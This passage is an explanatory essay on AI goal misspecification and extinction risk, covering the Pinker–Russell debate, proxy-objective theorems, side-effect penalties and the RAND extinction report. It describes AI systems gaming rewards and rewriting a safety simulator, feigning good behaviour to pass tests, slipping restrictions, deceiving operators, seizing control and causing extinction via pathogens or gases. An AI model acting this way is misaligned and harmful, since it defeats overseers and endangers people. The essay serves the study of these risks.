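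Russell made the same point in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), in reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks had said that any program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people gave it would understand the problems it was causing them. Russell replied that the program might well understand those problems, but that they would be "none of its concern". If the best plan for reaching the goal causes problems for people, the goal must have left out something they value.

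Pinker should find this hard to dismiss, because he accepts the premise behind it. In the Popular Science extract, he says that being smart is not the same as wanting something. In a later exchange, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), he wrote that goals are neither intelligent nor unintelligent and have to come from outside the system. He uses this to argue against people who expect an intelligent machine to want power. But if goals have to come from outside, so does concern for human life. A machine's skill at balancing conflicting goals won't help people if their survival isn't one of those goals.

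In the same exchange, Pinker mocked the idea that anyone would give an AI a single "preposterously generic" goal, such as making people happy. He may be right that engineers wouldn't do this, but that doesn't show that a machine with the wrong goals would be unintelligent. Giving a machine many goals also wouldn't guarantee that they included the most important one.

Pinker and Loosemore assume that the machine acts on the instruction as it understands it, while Bensinger and Russell think it acts on the objective its makers built into it. Suppose a machine can either entertain people, which produces 60 units of pleasure, or drug them, which produces 100. The machine is certain that its makers would accept the entertainment. At first it knows little about people and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its makers would accept the drug. After studying people, it lowers this to 1 per cent.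 A machine built to do what its makers meant counts the pleasure only if they would accept the method.

| Objective as built | Entertainment | Drug, before studying people | Drug, after studying people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the makers meant | 60 | 0.70 × 100 = 70 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 |
| Produce pleasure | 60 | 100 | 100 |

The first machine would start by drugging people because it misunderstands its makers, and would switch to entertainment once it knew better. The second would also start by drugging people, but would continue after learning the same facts about its makers, because those facts don't affect its goal.

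When the programmers say that its reasoning may be faulty, the second machine can also do what Loosemore thought impossible: agree, check everything again and find that the drug still produces the most pleasure. It has made no error by the standard it was built to apply, so it can carry on without a doctrine of infallibility. Loosemore's argument works better for a machine that is unsure of its goal, since it has a reason to listen. Russell also wants engineers to stop building machines that optimise a fixed objective, but unlike Loosemore, he doesn't expect a badly designed one to repair itself.

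Bostrom answers Pinker's point about testing, in a passage IEET quotes, by arguing that the second machine has a practical reason to find out what its makers meant. Like the pi machine, it would cooperate only for as long as it had to, and knowing what they meant would help it pass for the first machine. The better it understands them, the less a successful test proves. IEET warns that this reasoning has "significant epistemic costs". One is surely that it becomes hard to say what would count as evidence of good motives if good behaviour never does.

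Pinker also expects the safety culture of advanced societies to remove serious risks. Russell replied that those societies still had Chernobyl and Fukushima, and that a safety culture consists of people pointing out what could go wrong and finding ways to prevent it.

### Whether intelligence would discover the right goals

Bensinger and Russell assume that learning more would not change the machine's goal. The moral objection to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which also applies here, depends on two claims: that there are moral truths to find, and that finding them changes what the finder does. Even a moral realist could reject the second claim.

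Russell traces his answer to the philosopher David Hume and illustrates it with a self-driving car. As engineers make the car a better driver, it doesn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody has a moral reason to avoid those addresses, and a realist will say that real reasons are different. But the realist still has to explain what in the car's program would make a new belief change its destination. If the pleasure machine came to believe that drugging people is wrong, the second row of the table would stay the same.

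Human beings seem to offer a better case for the objection, since children outgrow many of their goals as they become more intelligent. This suggests that learning can change what some minds want. But people have also learned why evolution made sex pleasurable without concluding that contraception is abhorrent. A 2017 MIRI research agenda, quoted in Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), uses this example to show that a mind can understand the process that made it without adopting that process's "purpose". Even if a machine's goals did change, despite its instrumental reason to protect them, they might not change in people's favour.

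### What language models changed

Pinker, Loosemore, Bensinger and Russell were arguing before anyone had a machine that could carry out a wide range of ordinary requests. By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could do so, and it usually did what its users meant. Barnett argued that this should make researchers at MIRI more optimistic. He separated three problems that are easy to confuse:

1. getting an AI to understand what people value;
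2. obtaining a function that people can inspect and use, and that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would;
3. getting an AI to care about those ratings.

Matthew Barnett's argument was about the second problem, which he said MIRI's researchers had also called hard. In a 2017 talk, for example, Nate Soares of MIRI discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares thought this was fairly realistic for fictional AI. Barnett didn't expect language models to make that sort of mistake. He thought engineers would soon be able to ask one whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers as the function they lacked. He agreed that MIRI had never expected the first problem to defeat a superintelligence, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 had solved the third.

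Yudkowsky replied under the essay that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people would approve of. He had stressed the complexity of human wishes because all of it has to get into the machine's preferences, which he considers far harder than getting it into the machine's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball-bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Barnett complained that Yudkowsky was refuting a view Barnett had explicitly said he didn't hold.

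Another participant summed up Barnett's idea as short code that calls GPT and asks it what is good, and Barnett accepted this as reasonably accurate. A critic replied that equally short code could dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up. Barnett's defenders thought this was a poor comparison, because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model could be part of the system that makes it. Including the model would make good advice much easier to get, but the system would still have to follow that advice.

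Some hope that an AI with a clear concept of human welfare might be easier to train to pursue it, but a commenter objected that a better understanding of the world makes every goal easier to represent, including the wrong ones. Suppose that training favours simple goals, so that the chance of ending up with a goal that takes L bits to describe is proportional to 2^−L. If human welfare takes 110 bits and some unwanted goal takes 100, the unwanted goal is 2^10, or about 1,000, times as likely. If the AI learns so much that the figures fall to 20 and 10 bits, the ratio stays the same because the difference is still 10 bits. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones. Human welfare could just as well be the simpler goal.

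In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger later admitted, in a passage Barnett quotes, that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would be so good at language so early. The argument in Bensinger's essay depends on engineers having to give the genie its goal before it can understand them. A language model understands people while they can still correct it, so they can use that understanding to train it. This makes the problem look easier than it did in 2013, but it doesn't settle which motive the training produces, because a model that wants to do what people mean may behave the same as one that wants a high score.

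About a year later Barnett restated his case more simply. He wrote that language models both understand instructions and usually carry them out as the user intended, rather than taking them too literally like the machines in the old thought experiments. One of his defenders asked how anyone could be confident that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and had none of its own. Nobody had a good way to check, which is a problem for optimists too.

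One user asked ChatGPT every week for about a year to write a poem that didn't rhyme, and it almost always wrote one that did. Yet it could explain rhyme when he asked in a separate conversation, and it could identify the rhyming words in its own poem. Another commenter attributed the failure to a lack of ability, but that is hard to believe, because an older and much weaker OpenAI model, apparently without the same training on human ratings, managed an unrhymed poem about pizza. That training probably gave ChatGPT a strong and likely unintended tendency to rhyme, which its knowledge of rhyme did nothing to correct.

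Some pessimists accept that today's models interpret requests sensibly but expect misinterpretation to return in more capable systems, because small errors in an objective matter more when a system pursues it harder. Barnett asked Yudkowsky how capable an AI would have to be before this happened, and proposed testing whether a model could do many remote jobs and pursue goals for months while still following instructions as intended and letting people shut it down. The sixth case examines later experiments in which models knowingly do harm.

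More recent writing is largely about motives. Critics and defenders of *Superintelligence* both had to answer Yudkowsky's claim, quoted by IEET, that getting an AI's values 90 per cent right is like dialling nine digits of a ten-digit telephone number. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* grants that even minor flaws might matter in some systems, but proposes building AI that follows instructions safely instead. The most important motives would then be those that lead the AI to reject any option to go rogue, and the essay expects these to have more room for error. Such an AI might have a poor understanding of happiness and still refuse to drug anyone against their will. Its developers would have to make sure it still refused when drugging people was the easiest way to do its job.

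Some sceptics now doubt that language models have such motives. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that tales of AI systems that want to survive, seize resources and manipulate people reveal more about ourselves than about language models. It opens with a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television in 2024, in which GPT-4 went online to hire a human because it couldn't solve a captcha. It is sensible to warn against reading human ambitions into a text generator, but the pleasure machine has no such ambitions. It would drug everyone simply because its makers gave it the wrong thing to maximise.

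A superintelligence that drugged everyone because it sincerely believed they wanted it would have to understand people less well than GPT-4 did in 2023. The foresight argument is therefore right that an honest misunderstanding on that scale is unlikely. But the pleasure machine can predict every objection its makers would raise and drug them anyway, so it isn't misunderstanding them.

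## A goal that leaves people out

The machine with the drip has a reason to keep people alive, because its goal is about them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also imagined an AI that manages a factory and whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth into paperclips, and then as much of the universe as it can reach. The AI is following its instructions correctly. The factory's owner did want paperclips, but he didn't think to add that he wanted people to go on living.

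Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, tentatively attributes an older version of the story to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. Minsky's machine has to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. To do so, it turns the solar system into a computer, as the machine in Bostrom's 2002 scenario does. A proof can be finished, unlike a pile of paperclips, but the machine might use up everything people need to live before it finds one. Bostrom thought that even a fixed target might not prevent this. A machine that had to make exactly a million paperclips could never be completely certain it had counted correctly, so it might go on using resources to check.

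Bostrom calls this kind of failure infrastructure profusion. A machine converts whatever it can reach into equipment for serving its goal. The goal may be harmless, and the machine may achieve it just as its makers intended. As with the pi machine and the farmland, people die as a side effect because the machine uses what they live on for something else.

### A world with 100 units of land

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved what happens in a simple model when a machine's goal omits something people value. They describe the world by a list of features, such as the amount of food. People prefer more of each feature, but the features compete for limited resources. The machine's goal, which they call a proxy, covers only some of the features.

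Suppose the world has 100 units of land. Farms cover 60 units and the other 40 are empty. People need at least 30 units of farmland to survive. If p is the land under paperclip factories and f is the farmland, then

p + f ≤ 100

The machine's score is p. The machine builds on the empty land first, which benefits people because they gain paperclips and lose no food. After that, every new factory has to replace a farm. Replacing one unit of farmland adds 1 to the score, and the lost food subtracts nothing, so the machine has no reason to stop at f = 30 or at any other point. It ends with p = 100 and f = 0, and everyone starves.

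Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof works the same way. Suppose the machine has settled on a plan that leaves some omitted feature above its minimum. It could reduce that feature slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature in its goal. This would raise its score, so the plan was not the best one. Therefore, if the machine settles on a plan, that plan must put every omitted feature at its minimum.

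The lowest possible value of an omitted feature might be harmless. If 35 units of farmland were too marshy to build on, people in the example would survive. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which pursuing any proxy that omits something eventually makes people worse off without limit. At least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough, and changing the world too much in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. The second condition typically holds when people care less about each extra unit of something as they get more of it. Without that condition, there is always some incomplete goal that a machine could pursue forever while people's welfare kept returning to a tolerable level.

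The paper illustrates the theorem with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but the program optimises only two of these. At first the site improves by the designers' own standards, so a short trial would make the program look like a success. Later the site becomes worse than it was at the start, and this happens for all six possible pairs of features.

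The theorem assumes the machine gets the highest score the world allows, which requires knowledge. Suppose three machines manage the land, each with paperclips as its only goal.

| Machine | What it predicts | Factories | Farms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor predictor | Factories would sink into farm soil | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Good predictor | Factories would stand on farm soil | 100 | 0 | 100 |
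| Superb predictor | Factories would stand on farm soil, and everyone would starve | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The poor predictor leaves people enough to eat only because it is wrong about the soil. Correcting that error raises the score from 40 to 100 and kills everyone. The superb predictor also forecasts the famine, but the forecast doesn't affect its choice because food is not part of the score.

### When people are worth feeding

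Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves out one possible reason for sparing people. It assumes that reducing one feature always frees resources for the others, which is false if the factories need human workers, who have to eat. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) argues on similar grounds that a superintelligence with no concern for human welfare might still not take everything. If several such machines compete, people can move away from the ones that take the most. If there is only one, and nobody can escape it, it benefits from keeping people productive, just as a ruler who wants to tax his subjects again next year benefits from not plundering them. Even if it doesn't care about future production, people can refuse to produce more than they need to live on until it pays them in advance.

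Suppose the example also includes workers. The machine leaves 30 units of farmland to feed them, and their labour makes as many extra paperclips as 40 units of factories would. It scores 70 + 40 = 110, which is more than 100, so it spares them. If better robots later reduce the value of their labour to 20 units, sparing them gives only 70 + 20 = 90, and the machine takes the farms. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a machine that is short-sighted as well as impossible to punish or escape. But a patient machine would also stop feeding people if it expected their land to be permanently worth more than their work.

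### How much the designers would have to specify

The obvious remedy is to write a better goal. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to calculate how much information about people's wishes a safe goal would have to contain. They considered goals that depend only on outcomes, and machines that pursue a fixed goal with full knowledge of their surroundings.

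They begin by comparing two robots. One has random controls, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. The other is superintelligent and has a random goal. It does everything in its power to rearrange the world to suit that goal, and the result is unlikely to suit people. The danger therefore comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". Their main theorem sets a minimum on the information that a safe goal must contain:

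information ≥ K ÷ p

Here p is the highest chance a capable machine has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. K grows with the number of bits it takes to pick out one safe outcome. Dividing by p matters because a designer who describes a safe outcome in every detail has probably described one the machine can't reach, and so has to supply alternatives, about a million of them if p is one in a million.

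Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its goal is to reduce power cuts and pass safety simulations. Most of the cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent raises the danger level that triggers them and rewrites the simulator so that the software still passes. An outcome here is a complete record of what happens to the system. The researchers estimate that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designers might need millions or billions of descriptions.

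These figures are probably far too high, because the theorem assumes that learning whether one outcome is good gives no information about any other. A person who knows that a famine in France would be bad doesn't need to be told separately that a famine in Spain would be bad. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which similar outcomes are grouped together and share the same value, but it still assumes that learning about one group gives no information about another. They define a "catastrophe" as any result below a chosen threshold of value, which can include outcomes less severe than extinction.

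### The argument that almost any goal is fatal

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson examine an extreme form of it, the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, ends in human extinction. They call this the extinction-level Goodhart's law. They take no position on whether it is true, but they set out a typical argument for it in four premises.

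1. People will specify their values imperfectly, because ideas such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in physical terms.
2. An imperfect goal gives a machine reasons to disrupt its surroundings, because it can take almost anything apart for resources.
3. Disruption on an extreme scale would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment.
4. Restrictions on what the machine may do will fail if it is powerful enough.

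Premise 1 is true but too weak to support the argument. A machine's goal could be wrong about music and still give great weight to keeping people alive. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts that people will lose whatever the goal omits, but that loss is fatal only if they can't live without what was omitted.

Premise 2 is a form of instrumental convergence. For premise 3, Kovarik and colleagues add that people would probably resist, which could make it useful to kill them first. The argument therefore includes both deaths the machine merely foresees and deaths it aims at. Only the merely foreseen deaths contradict the stronger conclusion.

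They illustrate premise 4 with a robot whose makers draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could rub out the chalk, persuade someone outside to carry out its plans, or build a second robot that nobody has told to stay in the circle. It might also find a way of manipulating people that its makers never imagined. Real restrictions would be better than chalk, but the premise concerns a machine with unlimited power to find ways round them.

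A mathematical model would help test the argument, but only if it includes whatever the four premises depend on. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate this with a rocket pointed at the Moon. If someone objects that the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives, a model with a stationary Moon can't be used to check the objection. A model of extinction by AI must likewise build people and their welfare from smaller parts instead of treating them as ready-made labels. It must also include a machine that can dismantle almost anything, an outcome that represents extinction, and at least one realistic way around restrictions, such as other agents that the machine can influence.

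The world with 100 units of land is much too simple by this standard. It includes extinction, which many models do not, but its farmland is already labeled as such and the machine can only build factories. The example shows how pursuing a goal could kill people, but it doesn't show that pursuing real goals would.

A model that met every requirement might be too complicated for anyone to work out the machine's best strategy. Experiments with real machines might be dangerous, since they could require building the kind of AI that might cause extinction. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the danger, if it exists. Sceptics face the same problem, because a simple model in which everyone survives is no better evidence than one in which everyone dies. Researchers might still be able to test some parts of the argument separately.

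### Machines that stop before the extreme

The law predicts extinction only if a machine pursues its goal to the extreme, which Kovarik and colleagues allow may be impossible in practice. But people might die well before the extreme. In the land example, they begin to starve when factories cover more than 70 units. Nobody knows where the corresponding point lies for a real machine, or whether physical limits would stop the machine before it got there.

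Menezes argues that any superintelligence designed by people would eventually rewrite the rule that scores its actions and become inert, because it could defeat any safeguard they invented. He gives the example of a sliding-block puzzle that is worth 100 points, minus one for every move, so a machine that solves it in two moves gets 98. If the machine can also rewrite the scoring rule, it can give itself an infinite score without moving a block.

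Menezes's argument depends on whether the machine wants a high score or wants what the score measures. A machine that wants paperclips would expect to make fewer of them after such a change, so it would have a reason to leave its goal alone. A machine that wants only the score might do what he predicts, but Kovarik and colleagues point out that it could still want to survive for a long time to keep the score high, and resources would help with that.

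Modern training is also very different from giving a machine one goal and leaving it alone. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a system that interviews simulated patients. Besides its main reward, the system can receive penalties for eight kinds of safety failure, including inventing facts, overlooking warning signs and settling on a diagnosis too early. It can also receive penalties for technical errors and for conversations that go on too long.

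Adding terms to a goal makes omissions less likely, but a machine can still exploit any omissions that remain. In *ATLAS* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for using special tokens meant to help it reason about images. When they removed the penalty for overusing these tokens, the model produced up to 18.7 per answer to collect the reward, and its accuracy on a visual test fell from 51.3 to 47.0 per cent.

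Developers also limit how hard a system pursues its reward. They keep a language model close to the version that existed before this stage of training, and they stop training early. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, some level of restraint makes even a very imperfect goal do more good than harm. They also note that developers often stop a system's learning before they release it, so that it no longer explicitly optimises anything. They consider it an open question whether it might still behave as if it did. The paperclip machine is therefore a poor description of current AI, but restraining such a machine in these ways would make it less useful.

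Developers can also change the goal as problems appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds penalties during training, including one for "circular pseudo-profound dialogue" in creative writing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates can guarantee improvement, at least up to a point, if the machine never wastes resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If it may waste resources, only switching it off immediately guarantees that people lose nothing. A superintelligence might act too quickly for people to update its goal. Kovarik and colleagues warn that it might also treat people's approval as another score to maximise.

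### Penalising side effects

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is for the machine to leave every omitted feature as it was. The difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of them. Engineers have therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the world, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write in this form:

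reward − weight × change from a baseline

The penalty should stop a robot from breaking a vase to save a few seconds, but allow it to break eggs when someone has asked for an omelette. Whether it does both depends on its weight. Suppose the paperclip machine loses w points for each of the 60 units of farmland it builds on. It scores 40 if it builds only on the empty land and 100 − 60w if it builds everywhere. When w = 2, building everywhere scores −20, so the machine leaves the farms alone. When w = 0.5, building everywhere scores 70, so the machine builds on the farms and everyone starves.

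The choice of baseline can also cause problems. If the baseline is the world as the robot first found it, the robot has a reason to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a robot in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. The researchers also tried comparing the world with what it would have been if the robot had never acted. With this baseline, a robot earned its reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then put the vase back so that it would break. Similarly, a medical robot that cured a dying patient might then have a reason to kill him.

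They avoided both problems by comparing the result of each action with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing at that moment.

The designers must also decide how to measure the change. Relative reachability measures the options that an action destroys. For every possible state of the world, it asks how much harder that state has become to reach than it would have been under the baseline, and it takes the average:

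change = average over all states of max(reachability from baseline − reachability now, 0)

Suppose a robot has to push a box out of its way, and could have reached 10 arrangements of the room if it had done nothing. If it pushes the box into a corner, it can still reach 4 of them, so the change is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. If it pushes the box sideways, it can still reach 9, so the change is only 0.1. If neither push can be undone, a cruder measure based only on whether the robot can restore the baseline exactly would give both the maximum penalty.

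Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the machine a set of auxiliary goals and penalise it for changing how well it could achieve them:

change = average over auxiliary goals of |value attainable from baseline − value attainable now|

If one of the auxiliary goals were growing wheat, covering the farms with factories would incur a penalty. The bars in the formula mean that gains count as well as losses, so a machine would also be penalised for making itself much more powerful. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that in simple environments, agents using this method did their task and avoided side effects even when the auxiliary goals were chosen at random and nobody had told the agents what counted as a side effect.

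These experiments used tiny simulated worlds, but later work has adapted the idea to language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models. Its method raises the weight after a harmful action and lowers it after a safe one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target. This is useful for errors that people can survive, but with a target of one failure in 1,000 actions, that one failure could still kill everyone.

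Other researchers now measure side effects by listing what an agent may change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked what the user meant. When requests were clear, the models made unauthorised changes in 4.1 per cent of successful runs. The benchmark counts a change as unauthorised even if it does no damage. Listing the permitted changes is manageable for a calendar but would be much harder for a machine that can rebuild the world.

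All these penalties depend on foresight, because a machine can avoid only the effects it predicts. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a robot can put a vase on a conveyor belt without breaking it immediately, so a penalty based on the present state doesn't count the damage that comes later. Their method simulates what follows if the robot does nothing more. Turner and colleagues' version compares outcomes at one future moment and doesn't count anything that happens afterwards.

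A penalty would also give the pi machine a reason, which it otherwise lacks, to find out whether its cooling system poisons the air. Suppose the paperclip machine has a penalty of w = 2 and plans to build only on empty land, but waste from its factories would seep into the farms and ruin them. A machine that predicts poorly would miss this, calculate a penalty of zero and starve everyone by accident. A better predictor with the same penalty would foresee the loss of the farms and choose another plan.

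## A study of whether extinction is too hard to happen by accident

In the example with 100 units of land, everyone starves because the farms are the only source of food and the machine can build on all of them. The real world has more than eight billion people, some on remote islands or in the far north. Killing every one of them might take so much deliberate work that it couldn't happen as a side effect. Step 4 of the foresight argument would then hold even for an indifferent machine, because a machine that didn't aim at extinction would never make the effort.

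*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report that Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published at RAND in May 2025, supports this idea. Their hypothesis, as Vermeer gives it in Scientific American, was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They expected people to be too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to kill them all. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but the word "conclusively" makes that hard, because a scenario that only might kill everyone doesn't count. The team considered only human extinction, so a disaster that destroyed civilisation but left some people alive didn't count either.

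### Warheads, pathogens and greenhouse gases

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. The team considered three ways AI might lead to their use, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a news article that quotes the report at length. A government could give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could take control of the weapons without permission. Vermeer thinks some people would probably survive even if an AI launched every warhead, because the explosions couldn't hit everyone directly, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

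Disease is harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But he also thinks that a combination of pathogens could probably be close to 100 per cent lethal. The main obstacle would then be the people who never caught them, because communities would cut themselves off once they saw what was happening. The number of survivors depends on both how many people the disease misses and how many of the others it kills:

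survivors = population × (share missed + share infected × share of the infected who recover)

The table applies this to a population of 8 billion.

| People the disease misses | Death rate among the infected | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 800,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | about 1.6 million |
| None | 100% | 0 |

A disease that killed everyone it infected would still leave 800,000 survivors if it missed one person in 10,000. An AI that wanted the survivors dead would have to find them. The RAND team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but did not rule it out.

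The team thought that ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. However, some greenhouse gases are much more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. According to The Sociable, he and his colleagues called this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although they were unsure how AI would help cause it.

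### What an AI would need

Vermeer lists four things that an AI would need in order to kill everyone:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
4. the ability to carry on without people to support it.

The fourth is necessary because some people would still be alive when society began to collapse. The AI would have to deal with them while the power stations and data centres it depended on lost their staff. The team concluded that an AI missing any of the four would fail.

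Vermeer accepts that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps even unintentionally. The resulting extinction would be an accident on the developers' part, so when he writes that none of his scenarios could happen by accident, he must mean that the AI itself would have to be trying to cause extinction. The report's wording, as quoted by The Sociable, is clearer. It says that extinction in the three scenarios is not plausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". This is the stronger conclusion, but it covers only three methods.

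Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that catastrophe doesn't require an explicit intention to harm humanity, and could also come from misalignment, organisational failure or competition between developers. This claim is easier to defend than one about extinction alone, because they also count the irreversible collapse of civilisation and the permanent loss of human control as catastrophes. Vermeer could accept that a collapse needs no intention and still maintain that the last few thousand people are much harder to kill than the first few billion.

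### Difficulty and intention

Vermeer's team asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would try. The question therefore assumed intent, the first requirement. Because the team set out to describe attacks, it was almost certain to find that they required intent.

The finding still has a good argument behind it. Nobody is likely to complete a task by accident if it has many difficult steps that serve no other purpose. Hunting down the last uninfected villages is such a task. A machine that released a disease by mistake, or to weaken its opponents, would have no reason to pursue a village that had nothing it wanted and posed no threat.

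But something that is very hard to do by one method can be a side effect of another. A man who tried to kill every ant on a valley floor by stepping on them would surely miss some, while the dam builder kills them all by flooding it, without looking for any. Similarly, living far apart protects people from harms that have to reach them place by place, such as bombs and infections, but not from a change to the whole atmosphere. If no one can live in the new conditions, the outcome is the one in the last row of the table.

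*Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened today. A meteor has no aims, so extinction can happen without anyone seeking it. Vermeer therefore needs the narrower claim that nothing an AI did for other reasons would be as thorough as such a cataclysm. Three kinds of attack are not much evidence for that.

Other RAND researchers disagreed about the danger in a panel discussion described in The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*. Boudreaux and Alstott thought that AI threatened humanity's future, though not only through extinction. Welburn and Kalra did not regard AI as an irreversible threat at present, and Kalra pointed to human resilience over millions of years. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because any species that can look back on its history has survived so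 far, and for nearly all of human history nobody could have changed the whole planet's atmosphere.

### Survivors after a collapse

Vermeer and his colleagues also warn, in a passage that The Sociable quotes, that a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. The risk of extinction could therefore be high even if enough people survived to rebuild. They add that an adversary might combine several methods, in which case none would have to kill everyone by itself.

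The warning about natural catastrophes weakens the fourth requirement. An AI might cause a collapse and then ignore the survivors, or stop working altogether, and they might die out anyway. Suppose they need 1,000 years to recover, and in each of those years there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that kills them all. The chance that they die before they recover is

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095

or nearly 10 per cent. These numbers are only for illustration, and the yearly risk would presumably fall as the population grew and spread out again. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise include the preservation of "recovery capacity" among the factors that determine how severe a catastrophe is. The initial collapse wouldn't even require a superintelligence.

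It is debatable whether the AI would have caused such an extinction or only made it possible. Either way, no one would have had to pursue the last survivors, and the supposed need to do so was the main reason for thinking that extinction takes sustained effort.

### Taking control first

The main published criticism of the RAND report came from a non-profit group, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objected that nothing would restrict a future AI to the three methods the team examined, and that the team was trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves. It also thought they had overlooked how conquest usually works. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940, the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered:

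1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013 per cent

An AI that took control after killing a similar proportion of people could cause extinction later, by any method and as slowly as it liked.

Some readers of the criticism were not persuaded. One asked for a concrete strategy that the RAND team had missed. Another, who partly agreed with the critics, argued that the team had deliberately limited itself to methods of extinction, so bringing in loss of control changed the question. One of the critics replied that people who have lost control are easier to kill, as in many historical genocides. Vermeer and his colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

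The Rotterdam comparison shows that a takeover might require little killing, but the Dutch surrendered to an occupier who wanted to govern them, and most of them survived the war. The Observatory also writes that extinction would follow a takeover "if desired", which is consistent with Vermeer's view that an AI would have to aim for extinction to cause it.

Yet the criticism creates a problem for Vermeer that the Observatory doesn't pursue. Only the first of his four requirements is specific to killing people. An AI planning any very large project that people might oppose would also want control of physical systems, influence over people and independence from human maintenance. With those three abilities, it could carry out the project without wishing to cause extinction, and people would no longer have the control they needed to stop the project when they saw that it was killing them.

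### Gas as a by-product

Of the three routes, greenhouse gases are the most likely to cause extinction as a side effect, because nobody has to track down survivors. According to The Sociable, the RAND team ruled this out because an AI would have to hide such a large operation from human observers, which it could not do unintentionally. But hiding the operation would show only that the AI expected people to object. A company might conceal a leak to avoid paying for repairs, without wanting anyone to get hurt. Similarly, an AI could hide the operation intentionally while the deaths were only a foreseen side effect.

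An AI also would not always need to hide what it was doing. People have openly released carbon dioxide for decades as a by-product of things they wanted, while knowing that it warms the planet. An AI could be just as open if people could not stop it, or if they chose not to because they profited from its factories.

The quantity isn't impossibly large either. Vermeer points out that a few hundred megatons is less than the mass of plastic people produce every year. Suppose the lethal amount is 300 megatons. The gases last so long that most of what factories released over a century would still be in the air at the end of it. Releasing 300 megatons over that century would take 3 megatons a year, which is less than 1 per cent of the mass of plastic now produced annually.

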